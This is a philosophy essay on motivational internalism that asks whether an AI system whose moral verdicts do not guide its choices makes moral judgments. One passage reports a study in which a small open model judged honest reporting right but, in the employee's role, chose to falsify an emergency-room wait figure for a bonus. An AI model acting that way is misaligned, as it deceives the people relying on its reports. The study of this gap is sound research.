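# Motivational internalism and whether an unmoved system makes moral judgments

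## What is in dispute when someone calls an act wrong but is not moved?

Motivational internalism is a thesis in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of moral thought and talk rather than which acts are right. Internalists hold that nobody can judge an act wrong without at least some motivation to avoid it, while externalists hold that someone could make that judgment and have no such motivation. The dispute goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century, and for most of its history philosophers considered only moral judgments made by humans.

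Suppose a man falls on the stairs of an apartment building and calls for help. A neighbour hears him while she is on the phone with a friend. The friend asks whether it would be wrong to ignore him, and she answers, in an ordinary tone, that it would. She does not get up, and she does not hesitate, feel uneasy, look for an excuse or wish that somebody else would go. Now suppose a user describes the same scene to a language model and asks whether ignoring the man is wrong. The model outputs that it is. The user then asks the model to choose from a list of actions as if it were the neighbour, and it picks the one in which she carries on with her evening. Its earlier answer has no effect on the choice.

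Something close to the second half of this story happens in experiments. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave open models 248 short scenarios, each in two separate calls. In one call the model judges which option is right for a person in the story, and in the other it is put in that person's position and chooses. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency-room wait is thirty-eight minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on a figure below thirty. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently picked the honest entry as right, but in Dana's place it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. It chose against its own answer in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. The method detected no such gap in several other models.

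Philosophers would dispute whether the neighbour or the model has judged anything, so we need to distinguish the words from the state of mind behind them. In this section, a verdict is a statement that an act is right, wrong, required or permitted. A verdict need not be sincere, since actors on stage and liars produce them too. A moral judgment is the state of mind that a sincere verdict expresses. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, a survey of the debate by Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), also uses "judgment" for a mental state and not for a speech act. Without that restriction there would be little to discuss, since anyone can say that an act is wrong. Reblitz-Richardson calls the model's third-person answer its own moral judgment, but in these terms the experiment records verdicts.

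Motivation in the broad sense is any tendency to act, however weak or easily outweighed, and it need not be a feeling. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, uses the word more narrowly, for the desires and drives that push a person to act, and contrasts it with moral intention, a commitment to a future course of action for a moral reason. On Lu's usage, an AI system could intend to do right without having desires or feelings. (Lu denies that present language models have such intentions, citing how they are trained and generate text rather than tests of what they can do.) But an intention that steers conduct is a tendency to act, so a system with moral intentions of Lu's kind would have moral motivation in the broad sense, whether or not it felt anything.

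### Some motivation, not motivation that wins

Björklund and colleagues state the simple version of internalism as the claim that, necessarily, a person who judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. This is easy to satisfy because it requires only some motivation. Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, illustrate this with an example from Michael Smith. A friend persuades Smith that he ought to give to a famine appeal, and a collector then knocks at the door. Everyone expects him to give. If he doesn't, he may have changed his mind, or he may have been weak-willed. An internalist can accept the second explanation because a weak-willed person is still somewhat motivated to give. An internalist can even suggest that Smith's motivation was too faint for him to notice, which makes the thesis hard to refute by watching what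 people do.

The word "necessarily", on the other hand, makes the claim very strong. Many cases in which judgment and motivation go together would not establish it, and a single possible case of judgment without motivation would refute it. Much of the literature therefore discusses the amoralist, an imagined person who sincerely makes moral judgments but does not care about them. The neighbour is meant to be an amoralist.

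People sometimes also use "internalism" for a far more demanding view. In *The Republic*, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie read it, the rulers' knowledge of the good overcomes every contrary inclination. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a paper on the risk that advanced AI poses to humanity, discusses a "moral internalism" on which any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality must act on it. Anyone who hopes that a superintelligent system would behave well simply because it had worked out ethics needs a view this strong. Ordinary internalism is not enough, because it allows other motives to outweigh the moral one every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers have not been attracted to the stronger view.

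The difference also limits what the Dana scenario can show. When Reblitz-Richardson replaced the sentences about the bonus and the jobs with mundane ones, the model no longer chose the false entry most of the time. The model's verdict may have some influence on its choice, which the pressure outweighed in the original scenario. It's also possible that the verdict has no influence, and that without the bonus the model had nothing to gain by cheating. Counting final choices can't distinguish these explanations, and only the second would make the model like the neighbour.

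Externalists can accept that people like her are rare. They agree that moral judgments usually move people, and that when someone changes her mind about what is right, her motivation tends to change too. But they deny that this has to happen. On their account, a moral judgment moves a person only together with something else, such as a desire to be moral or affection for whoever needs the help.

### Three claims that do not seem to fit together

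Internalism matters to the rest of metaethics because of what happens when someone combines it with two other attractive ideas. Smith built his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* around the combination, and thirty years later Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still took it to be the central problem of the field. Simplified a little from the wording in Smith (2023), *The Refined Moral Problem*, the claims are these:

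1. Moral judgments are beliefs about a matter of fact, namely what it is right to do (cognitivism).
2. Whoever makes a moral judgment necessarily has some motivation to act on it (internalism).
3. Beliefs alone move nobody to act; motivation also takes a desire, which is a separate state from any belief (the Humean theory of motivation).

Suppose someone judges that they ought to help the man on the stairs. The first claim implies that this judgment is a belief. The second implies that anyone who makes it has some motivation to help, and the third that this motivation includes a desire. So having a certain belief would guarantee having a certain desire. But if the belief and the desire are separate states, it should be possible to have either without the other. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) presents the puzzle this way. Apparently, one of the claims must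 be rejected.

This reasoning descends from *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume observes that people often act from duty and hold back from what they think unjust. He adds that reason alone produces no action, and concludes that morality does not come from reason: "An active principle can never be founded on an inactive." Björklund and colleagues caution that scholars disagree about whether Hume himself made the modern argument against cognitivism.

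Smith sorts the traditional positions by the claim that each gives up.

| Position | Judgments are beliefs | Judgments necessarily motivate | Beliefs alone do not motivate | Smith's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncognitivism | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | A. J. Ayer |
| Externalism | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Philippa Foot |
| Anti-Humeanism | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | John McDowell |

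Each view explains the neighbour differently. For a noncognitivist, to judge an act wrong is to have an attitude against it, closer to a desire than to a description. This explains the link with motivation, and it means that a woman without the attitude has not judged that ignoring the man is wrong, whatever she told her friend. An externalist can accept that she believes it would be wrong and say that she lacks a desire that moral education happens to give most people. Anti-Humeans think the fault is in her beliefs. Some of them think that a moral belief moves a person directly and others that it first produces a desire, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on all these views a failure of motivation comes from a failure of cognition. They would say that she has not understood something about the man's situation.

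The best-known support for the Humean theory is the idea that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the idea in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief, like the record, ought to match the world, while a desire, like the shopping list, guides its owner in changing it. It would then be odd for one state to have both directions of fit.

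The direction-of-fit metaphor has proved difficult to make precise. Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when a person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire tends to last and disposes her to bring about what she wants. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, answered with counterexamples. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win as soon as it starts to lose. These cases weaken any argument that moves straight from the metaphor to the Humean theory, though they do not show that belief and desire are the same thing. Anti-Humeans also reply that a single state could fit the world in one respect and motivate in another. On this view, the virtuous person is in one state that is both a belief that the man ought to get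 help and a desire that he get it.

### How strict is the conflict?

The three claims as stated do not contradict one another. Faraci and McPherson mention the possibility that everyone who makes moral judgments also wants to do what she ought, in which case judgment and motivation would always go together even if judgments were ordinary beliefs. But it is hard to explain why no possible judge could lack that desire. The philosopher Jon Tresan offers another way to reconcile the claims, which treats the link as a matter of labelling. A "Tuesday belief" is any belief that someone holds on a Tuesday. Necessarily, people have Tuesday beliefs only on Tuesdays, and nobody looks for a psychological mechanism to explain this. Perhaps a belief likewise counts as a "moral judgment" only when motivation accompanies it. If so, internalism could be true, but we could not infer from it what kind of state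 the neighbour is in.

Smith keeps all three claims. On his view, a moral judgment is a belief about what everyone would want if fully rational. A person who has the belief without the matching desire is being irrational, and the desire, when she does have it, is still a separate state from the belief. The three claims are compatible because Smith's internalism has an "other things being equal" clause. Star explains in the encyclopedia entry *Smith, Michael* that this clause amounts to a condition that the judge be practically rational. Star also reports the philosopher David Brink's complaint that, once internalism has such a clause, the three claims were never strictly inconsistent.

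Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, tries to rule out Smith's solution. Sinhababu's version of the theory has two parts. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can produce a new desire only if it starts from a desire. The second part implies that people cannot reason from only a belief about what a rational person would want to wanting it, so cognitivism and internalism cannot both be true of human beings.

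Sinhababu, though, defends the Humean theory only as a truth about human psychology, and leaves open that some non-human agent might have moral beliefs that move it on their own. An argument that relies on this version of the theory therefore cannot settle what a language model's moral judgments would have to be like, if it made any, because settling that would take evidence about the model.

### Judgments and reasons

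Whether the neighbour's judgment must move her is a different question from whether she has a reason to help. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "reason" has two senses. Smith separates motivating reasons, the psychological states that cause an action, from normative reasons, the considerations that justify it. The neighbour has no motivating reason to go out to the stairs, but she may still have a normative one.

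Moral rationalists think that she must, because on their view an obligation always brings a normative reason with it. Foot compared morality with etiquette. Etiquette requires a person who receives a letter in the third person to answer in the third person, even if that person cares nothing for etiquette, yet nobody concludes that someone who answers in the first person is irrational. Foot asked why morality should be different. Internalism about reasons, associated mainly with Bernard Williams, is the separate claim that a person has a reason to do something only if her existing desires and other motives could lead her to do it.

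Suppose that moral rationalism and internalism about reasons are both true, and that nothing the neighbour wants could ever lead her to help. Then she has no reason to help, and so no obligation, which makes her moral judgment false. It does not follow that she has made no judgment, since judgments can be false. Internalism about judgments concerns what it takes to make a moral judgment at all, true or false. An externalist about judgments can also be a moral rationalist, and say that she has an excellent reason to help, knows it, and does not care.

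### Judging, and being worth listening to

An AI system is unmoved, as the term is used here, if its moral verdicts have no tendency to guide its own choices. If simple internalism is true, such a system's verdicts express no moral judgments, however fluent and well argued they are. They might instead be reports of what people would judge. If externalism is true, the lack of motivation does not rule out moral judgment, but the system would still need beliefs about what is wrong, not merely about what people call wrong.

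*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a study that asks a model three separate questions: whether an act is morally acceptable, what people would actually do, and what the model itself would do ("Do you report?"). The model's answer to the last question is still only a statement about a choice.

Someone who asks an unmoved system whether she may break a promise to her sister has a more practical worry about whether to follow the answer. A doctor who smokes can be right about tobacco, and a system that doesn't care about promises may likewise be right about when to keep them. But caring may be part of how anyone notices what is at stake in breaking a promise, in which case the system's indifference would make its advice worse. Even if we settled whether an unmoved verdict is a judgment, we would still have to ask whether that should affect how far she relies on it.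 A system that makes no genuine moral judgments could still predict very accurately what a thoughtful person would conclude, and a system that does make them could be wrong about her case.

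## Why would a moral judgment have to move whoever makes it?

The best-known argument for internalism starts from the observation that people who change their minds about what is right usually begin to act differently. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that externalists can explain this only by attributing to good people a motive that would make them worse.

### The practicality requirement

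In the book, Smith defends the practicality requirement, a weaker thesis than simple internalism. According to this requirement, if someone judges that it is right for her to do something in certain circumstances, she is either motivated to do it in those circumstances or practically irrational.

Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, explains that the irrationality Smith has in mind includes weakness of will, depression, apathy, addiction and compulsion. A severely depressed man might judge that he ought to visit his sister and feel no inclination to go. A simple internalist has to deny that he has made the judgment or insist that he has a motivation too faint to notice. Smith can accept the case as described, because the practicality requirement rules out only a person who judges, is unmoved, and has nothing wrong with her practical reasoning.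 The neighbour who ignores the man on the stairs seems to be like this, since she is neither depressed nor struggling with temptation. Smith would have to say that she is irrational in some less obvious way, or that she has not judged that ignoring him is wrong.

Smith would explain the less obvious fault by saying that her desires do not cohere with her belief about what she would want if she were fully rational. Strandberg doubts that Smith has clearly shown that moral judgments, understood as beliefs of this kind, would be both motivating and objective. But the argument from change does not rely on this account, so we can assess the argument separately.

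### When a voter changes her mind

Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, illustrates the argument with someone who has always voted for the libertarian party. A friend convinces her that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and she comes to want to vote for them. Smith's reasoning about such cases has five steps:

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her judgment about what is right, her motivation reliably changes to match.
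2. Either the judgment itself accounts for this, or a separate desire does.
3. The only separate desire that could account for it is a desire to do whatever is right.
4. Someone whose moral motivation all came from that desire would not be a good person.
5. So the judgment itself accounts for the change in motivation.

Smith restricts his observation to good and strong-willed people because everyone agrees that the motivation of wicked or weak-willed people may not follow their moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Copp has doubted that moral motivation is as reliable as philosophers suppose, even with this restriction. Most externalists accept that motivation reliably follows judgment in good and strong-willed people, but they disagree with Smith about why.

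Internalists can simply explain why a voter's motivation changes when her moral judgment does. She used to judge that it was right to vote libertarian, and that judgment moved her. Now she judges that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and the new judgment moves her instead.

Externalists have to add a desire, and Smith thinks they have little choice about which one. The voter's old desire to vote libertarian won't help. If judgments do not bring motivation with them, she might go on wanting to vote libertarian while thinking it wrong. Lillehammer notes that a desire to do some right thing or other would also be too weak. She could satisfy it by giving blood and then vote as she always has. She seems to need a standing desire to do whatever is right, because what she wants to do would then change whenever her judgment did.

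### Wanting to help and wanting to do right

Suppose Ruth lends money to a friend who cannot pay her rent. We might say that Ruth wants to do what is right, but this can be read in two ways. On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), Ruth wants to do something she thinks is right, namely lend the money. She may want to do it simply because her friend is in need, in which case her desire is not about rightness. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), Ruth wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, and she lends the money because she has concluded that this is the right thing to do.

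Jamie Dreier, quoted in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish* (Carbonell 2013), points out that a person could have the *de dicto* desire to do whatever is right without any idea of what the right thing is. What this desire leads her to do also changes with her judgment. If Ruth became convinced that it is wrong to lend money to friends, the desire would lead her to refuse, but her concern for her friend would not, because her friend would still need the money.

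This flexibility makes the desire useful to externalists, but Smith thinks it is the wrong motive for a good person. Good people care directly about honesty, justice and how their friends and children are doing. To care only about doing what one believes to be right is, in Smith's words, "a fetish or moral vice". Smith compares it with Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man needs to think that she is his wife and also that morality permits him to save her, he has "one thought too many". Similarly, Ruth's friend might feel hurt to learn that Ruth cared about her only because caring about friends is right.

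Tenenbaum, in *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*, shows that the practicality requirement itself implies that a good person would want, *de dicto*, to do what is right. She presumably judges that it is right to do what is right, so if she is rational, she is motivated to do it. Smith's objection therefore has to be about where her other concerns come from. On the picture he attributes to externalists, Ruth wants to help her friend only because she wants to do right and believes that helping is right.

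### Can externalists manage without this desire?

Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, argues that externalists can usually explain why someone's motivation changes with her moral judgment without assuming that she wants to do right as such. Suppose a woman thinks it right not to give money to the beggars in the town centre because she believes they would spend it on drugs. When she learns that they would not, she judges that it is right to give, and starts giving. She has always wanted to help people in need and thought that doing so makes an act right. Only her belief about the beggars has changed, and this explains both her new judgment and her new motivation without a further desire to do right as such.

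It is harder to explain cases in which someone changes her view of what makes acts right. Suppose the woman used to think that what matters is helping people to take care of themselves, and now thinks it is helping people in need. Strandberg suggests that she may already have had some desire to help people in need, which starts to guide her once she thinks about which acts would do so. Something like this probably happens when an egoist becomes more altruistic, since most egoists have felt some sympathy. But it's less clear why the woman's old motivation should fade. If she still wants people to take care of themselves, she should still feel some reluctance to give, but Smith observed that good people lose the old motivation as well as gain the new one.

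Strandberg accepts that a few cases will remain in which a new moral view does not connect with anything the person already wanted. Externalists have proposed other mechanisms that could explain these cases. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects Smith's defence of the practicality requirement and suggests, among other possibilities, that a good person may be disposed to want, immediately and for its own sake, whatever she comes to believe is right. Dreier suggests that the good person has a second-order desire (a desire about her own desires) to care directly about whatever she judges to be right.

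Tenenbaum objects to Dreier that wanting a desire does not produce it, even in a rational person. Someone may want to like Brussels sprouts for their own sake and still dislike them. Tenenbaum says that if we add a mechanism that turns the second-order desire into a first-order one, we might as well have it start from the moral belief. Copp proposes something close to this. An internalist may complain that Copp's disposition only restates the fact that Smith wanted to explain, but the practicality requirement is not much more informative about what goes on in the voter's mind. Lillehammer makes a similar point and adds that how some people come to be moved by their judgments is a psychological question, which we cannot answer by thinking about the meaning of moral words.

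David Brink explains moral motivation without a special mechanism. If Hume was right that sympathy is a deep part of human nature, most people will have some desire to do what they think morality requires. Moral motivation could then be widespread and predictable without being necessary. But sympathy alone would not explain why people are motivated by moral judgments that have nothing to do with anyone's suffering.

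### Is it a fetish to want to do right?

Other replies accept that good people want to do what is right as such, but deny that anything is wrong with this. Copp argues that a good person could have this desire and also directly want the good of the people she loves.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir developed this reply in a 1999 article, *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation*. Svavarsdóttir calls the motive "the desire to be moral", meaning a desire to do what is morally valuable or required, under that description. It leads a person who judges that she ought to do something to want to do it. She need not be thinking of the desire to be moral when she acts, and the new desire can become independent of it. Ruth might first visit a lonely relative because she thinks she should, and later go because she cares how he is. Svavarsdóttir would hesitate to admire someone in whom this never happened. But real moral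 fetishism, as Svavarsdóttir describes it, involves holding oneself and others to rigid standards while refusing to consider what justifies them, and a person can want to be moral without doing that.

Lillehammer gives three examples in which the desire seems to be a good thing to have:

- A man who has always thought morality undemanding comes to believe that it requires him to sacrifice everything he has. He does so because he wants to do what is right, and not yet because he cares directly about what the sacrifice is for.
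- A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She is indifferent to her husband's feelings that evening, but she judges that an affair would be wrong and does not have one.
- A father learns that his son is a murderer and will be executed if he reports him. He judges that it is right to go to the police, and goes.

The last example is the most persuasive. We would think worse of the father if he had a direct desire to send his son to his death.

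These cases also show why Williams's example does not support Smith very well. As Lillehammer and Carbonell point out, the man who saves his wife has not changed his mind about anything. He should have cared about her all along, so it is disturbing if he has to consult morality first. It doesn't follow that something is wrong with a person who relies on her desire to do right just after her moral views have changed. Carbonell adds that deep commitments ought to be slow to change. If a devoted painter decides that he must give up art for a more demanding moral life, part of him should still want to paint, and meanwhile his desire to do right can get him to act. The desire to do right is also useful before a person has reached a judgment. A voter who does not know whether raising the minimum wage would be right has no direct desire to vote either way, but if she wants to do what is right, she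 will try to find out.

Strandberg raises a problem about whom the argument concerns. If a "good" person is someone who reliably recognises what makes acts right, she will not change her mind about it, so in her case there is no change of the difficult kind to explain. If a "good" person is just someone who does what she judges to be right, however mistaken she is, nothing about her character tells us that she must be moved by direct concern for others. Smith later made clear that the argument is about people of the latter sort, and began to call them "moralists". The change of label weakens the charge of fetishism, because it is much less surprising that a moralist would be moved by the thought that something is right. (Strandberg acknowledges that goodness may come in degrees, so some fairly good people could still change their minds about fundamental questions.)

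### Smith's answer to the critics

Smith replied in 1997 to Brink, Copp and a third critic, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord. In that reply, reprinted as *In Defence of The Moral Problem* (Smith 2009), Smith concedes that reading their articles first would have made the book clearer. But Smith does not accept that externalists can simply attribute both kinds of desire to the good person. Suppose that only her desire to do right produces and sustains her moral motivation. If she also cared about her family for their own sake, this concern would persist even if she came to believe that morality required something else, and it could then interfere with her doing right. Smith concludes that she would have to avoid caring about her family directly, which no good person would do.

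Tenenbaum responds that the desire to do right can settle conflicts between direct concerns without replacing any of them. Mary cares about honesty and about her friend Larry's feelings. At first she thinks she should always tell the truth, and is ready to tell Larry that his poetry is juvenile. Then her friends persuade her that it is sometimes right to lie to spare someone's feelings, so she praises the poems instead. Her desire to do right adds weight first to honesty and later to Larry's feelings, but she cares directly about both throughout. If she still feels a little uncomfortable about the lie, this seems to be a point in her favour.

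Smith's charge of fetishism also depends on what it means for one desire to derive from another. Brink seems at some points to hold that the charge applies only to instrumental desires, which are desires for something as a means to something else. Externalists need not say that helping the poor is a means to doing right. Tenenbaum thinks it more plausible that helping the poor is one way of doing right, as a walk in the park with your daughter is one way of spending time with her. She has no reason to feel slighted if you go because you enjoy her company, but she might if you go because you have resolved to be a better parent and would rather be at work. Smith needs a definition of "derivative" that covers only the second case, and Tenenbaum tries several without finding one that does.

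Tenenbaum concedes something to Smith. At least for externalists who think moral properties are natural properties, the reliable motivation of good people requires a basic desire to do what is morally right, and giving that desire a central role may still be odd.

### A taste for clams

Wallace (2001), commenting on Svavarsdóttir's article, makes a different charge of fetishism. Wallace agrees that simple internalism is false and that wanting to be moral is compatible with being a good person. But on Svavarsdóttir's account, some people happen to want to be moral and others don't, much as some people like clams. Nothing in the account explains why anyone ought to want to be moral. So for all the account shows, morality might be a collective fetish, something people care about that does not deserve their concern.

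Svavarsdóttir (2001) replies that it can be a contingent fact that a person has a desire and still be true that she ought to have it. Similarly, someone who believes that the match is off if it is raining, and that it is raining, is rationally required to conclude that the match is off, but whether she does is a contingent fact about her mind. Svavarsdóttir also says that a theory of which psychological states move people should not be expected to show that they are right to be moved. This seems correct, though Svavarsdóttir admits that the theory is incomplete. It does not yet explain how the state of mind of someone who helps because she thinks that the rightness of helping justifies it differs from that of someone who reaches for a sweet because she wants something sweet.

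Wallace's own proposal, the motivation requirement, is little help to Smith. Wallace holds that people are necessarily motivated to act as morality requires, to the extent that they deliberate correctly and are otherwise practically rational. Correct deliberation includes recognising that moral considerations are reasons to act. So a person could judge that an act is wrong, deny that this gives her any reason to avoid it, and be unmoved. In Wallace's view, she would be mistaken about reasons but not irrational, and she would still have made a moral judgment. Wallace explicitly says that the requirement cannot be used to test theories of what moral judgment is.

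### From good people to everyone

Even if externalists had no good account of why the voter changes, the practicality requirement would not follow directly, because Smith's observation is about good and strong-willed people and the requirement is about everyone who makes moral judgments. Lillehammer suggests that externalists could treat the observation as part of what we mean by "good and strong-willed", since we do not call people that if their motivation does not follow their judgments. Similarly, a punctual guest reliably leaves home earlier when she learns that dinner is at seven rather than eight, but nobody concludes that it would be irrational to believe that dinner is at seven and not care about being late.

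Lillehammer also argues that the requirement is too strong. Suppose a man becomes convinced that morality requires him to kill disabled infants, but is not moved to do it. The practicality requirement implies that he is practically irrational. Lillehammer thinks this is far from obvious, and that always being moved by one's moral judgments, however terrible, would be a moral fetish of its own. Smith could answer that the man's attitudes do conflict, and that he should resolve the conflict by giving up the judgment. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on Smith's own account of moral judgment, which externalists do not share.

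The fetishism argument therefore does not refute externalism, but it gives externalists good reason to say that decent people care about others directly, which nearly all of them already say. Internalists keep some advantage in the cases that remain after Strandberg's argument, because they can explain motivation by the judgment alone, while externalists need a further desire or disposition. But if some people make moral judgments without caring, the simpler explanation is false.

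### A system that is neither good nor strong-willed

The argument from change does not apply directly to an unmoved system, because its choices do not change when its verdicts do, so there is no reliable connection between them to explain. An externalist would say that the system may be making moral judgments without the desire that usually accompanies them. Smith would have to say either that it makes no moral judgments or that it makes them and is practically irrational. Calling it irrational is awkward, because depression and weakness of will disrupt a motivation that a person would otherwise have, and a system whose verdicts have never guided its choices may have no such motivation to disrupt.

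An indirect argument could start from why good people change. If the best explanation is that moral judgments by their nature motivate any rational person who makes them, then a state without that nature is not a moral judgment, whether it occurs in a person or a machine. But the argument works only if this internalist explanation is clearly better than its rivals, and so far it is not.

Finding a system whose choices followed its verdicts would not help internalists much. Suppose developers train a model to disapprove of flattery, and it then flatters users less. The new verdict might have changed its behaviour. But the developers might also have trained it to act on whatever verdicts it gives, a disposition like the one Copp describes in good people. Or the same training might have changed the verdict and the behaviour separately.

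## Can a person sincerely judge an act wrong and not care?

David Brink used the amoralist to argue against internalism in his 1986 article *Externalist Moral Realism* and again in chapter 3 of *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989).

### Brink's amoralist

Brink is interested in the moral sceptic who accepts that some acts are wrong and asks why she should care, rather than the one who doubts that anything is really right or wrong. Philosophers since Plato have tried to answer her, for example by arguing that just people live happier lives. The amoralist is an extreme version of this sceptic who believes that certain acts really are wrong, not merely that people call them wrong. Brink thinks her question is intelligible, even if it has a good answer, but if internalism were true, nobody could be in a position to ask it.

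This argument does not quite refute internalism. "Why should I be moral?" is a request for a reason, and people can want a reason to do something they already have some inclination to do. A student may wonder why she should keep an inconvenient promise while feeling uneasy about breaking it. An internalist can therefore agree that the question makes sense and deny only that someone could accept the obligation, ask the question and have no inclination at all to comply.

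Total indifference is also harder to find than it seems. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, points out that a person who thinks swearing is wrong may swear freely and still bring up her children not to swear, or vote for the No Swearing Party. Her judgment motivates her, though not to stop swearing herself. Externalists often mention bullies who know they should leave a classmate alone, or co-workers who have an affair they believe is wrong. But these people may just have stronger competing motives.

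We can stipulate that the neighbour who ignores the man on the stairs has not even a faint motive to do otherwise. Brink thinks we can at least conceive of such a person. Lenman replies that this assumes what Brink wants to prove, because someone who makes a genuine moral judgment without caring is conceivable only if externalism is true. The internalist then has to explain what the neighbour is doing when she says ignoring the man is wrong.

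### Judging in inverted commas

R. M. Hare had already suggested an explanation in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He held that someone who says "I ought to do this" makes a value judgment only if she recognises that accepting it commits her to accepting the command "Let me do this". But a man may say that he ought to call on the family next door and mean only that people in his town expect it. Hare called this an "inverted commas" use, since the man could have put quotation marks around "ought" to show that the standard was other people's.

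An inverted-commas judgment is a claim about what other people call right or wrong. An anthropologist could make the same claim, and nobody would expect it to motivate her. If the neighbour uses "wrong" this way, she has correctly reported that people condemn those who ignore cries for help, but she has not judged that ignoring the man is wrong.

Brink complains that this does not take the amoralist seriously enough. Lenman answers that if internalists can explain everything that apparently amoral people say and do, we need not suppose that any of them are amoralists of Brink's kind.

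An amoralist who disagrees with everyone around her is harder to explain. Suppose Nadia's friends see nothing wrong with eating pork. She tells them that they are mistaken, describes in detail how pigs suffer on farms, and then orders a pork chop without reluctance. She can't be reporting that her friends think eating pork is wrong, because they don't. Lenman compares amoralists like this to an atheist who thinks he interprets Scripture better than believers do. Similarly, Nadia may have worked out that her friends' own principles about cruelty forbid them to eat pork.

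This is a reasonable answer, but it makes inverted-commas judgments much less like reports of opinion. To reach her conclusion, Nadia has to decide which of her friends' principles are basic and which of their exceptions are arbitrary, which is a large part of what anyone does when thinking about a moral question. Lenman concedes that the answer fails for an amoralist whose views differ almost completely from everyone else's, and says we would not know what such a person was talking about.

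Not everyone could use moral words in Hare's inverted-commas sense. If everyone meant by "good" only "what other people consider good", we would have to apply the same definition to those other people's use of "good", and so on without end. Lenman concludes that the inverted-commas sense depends on the existence of ordinary moral judgments. Externalists can agree, because they think the amoralist makes ordinary moral judgments too.

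### Colour words without sight

According to Smith, amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail". *The Moral Problem* uses an analogy with colour to show how somebody could use moral words accurately and still fail.

Suppose a woman blind from birth wears a device that detects how surfaces reflect light and lets her feel the differences through her skin. She learns to call ripe tomatoes red and grass green, and she is right as often as a sighted person. The same properties of objects explain her use of colour words and everyone else's. But she has never had a visual experience of red. Has she mastered the concept of red, or can she only tell reliably which things are red?

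Philosophers disagree about whether a blind woman who uses colour words reliably is making colour judgments. Some think she is not, because nobody can master colour concepts without being able to have the relevant visual experiences. Others think reliable use is enough. Smith doesn't claim that the example settles the matter, only that her reliability can't settle it, since both sides already accept that she is reliable. Similarly, an externalist can't prove that the amoralist has moral concepts by pointing out that she applies the word "wrong" to the correct acts. Accuracy is not enough if having moral concepts requires being disposed to act on moral judgments, as having colour concepts may require sight. To show that moral concepts do require this disposition, Smith argues that moral motivation reliably changes with moral judgment, but this argument is inconclusive.

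Research on blind people suggests how much a person can learn about colour without seeing it. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* describes a 1978 study by Gloria Marmor, a researcher at Princeton. Marmor gave participants 36 cards, each with a pair of colour words, and asked them to rank the pairs by similarity, deciding, for example, whether green is more like gold than it is like red. Marmor used the answers to construct colour wheels, and those of people blind since infancy differed in some ways from those of sighted people. But the article concludes that blind adults generally end up saying and believing similar things about the visual world to sighted people. So they learn how colours relate to one another without any device like the one in Smith's example. A philosopher who thinks that colour concepts require sight can still reply that these adults don't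 know what red looks like.

It is less obvious what the amoralist is missing. If the blind woman gained her sight, she would learn what red looks like. If the neighbour began to care, she would go out to the stairs, but she need not have learned anything new about the man or why it is wrong to ignore him. Anti-Humeans could reply that she would now understand his need differently. Smith cannot easily say this, because he holds that the desire to help is a separate state from any belief.

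Sight is also how people usually find out which things are red, and the device replaces it. Motivation normally follows a moral judgment rather than helping a person reach it. Unless caring helps people notice what matters, the amoralist can find out what is wrong as everyone else does, by thinking about who would be hurt and whether anyone has made a promise, and she needs no substitute for the motivation she lacks.

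The analogy is weaker still for people who used to care. Someone who goes blind at forty does not lose her concept of red. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, discusses Richard Joyce's example of the Marquis de Sade's character Eugenie, who has a sensitive moral education before a group of libertines corrupts her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and debauchery wicked, but she is now repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked. Bromwich says many philosophers find such a purely evil person implausible. But we can imagine a milder version in which Eugenie simply stops caring. If losing her motivation is like losing her sight, she should still have her moral concepts.

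A similar example of Lenman's is more favourable to internalists. Alien scientists whose species does not eat study, out of curiosity, a property that happens to belong to all and only the things humans find delicious. Their findings would excite human chefs, but the scientists have no concept of deliciousness, and they are not judging food to be delicious without caring about it. This seems right, because to call something delicious is partly to say what it is like to eat. But internalists and externalists disagree about whether calling an act wrong is similarly connected with how the speaker responds to it.

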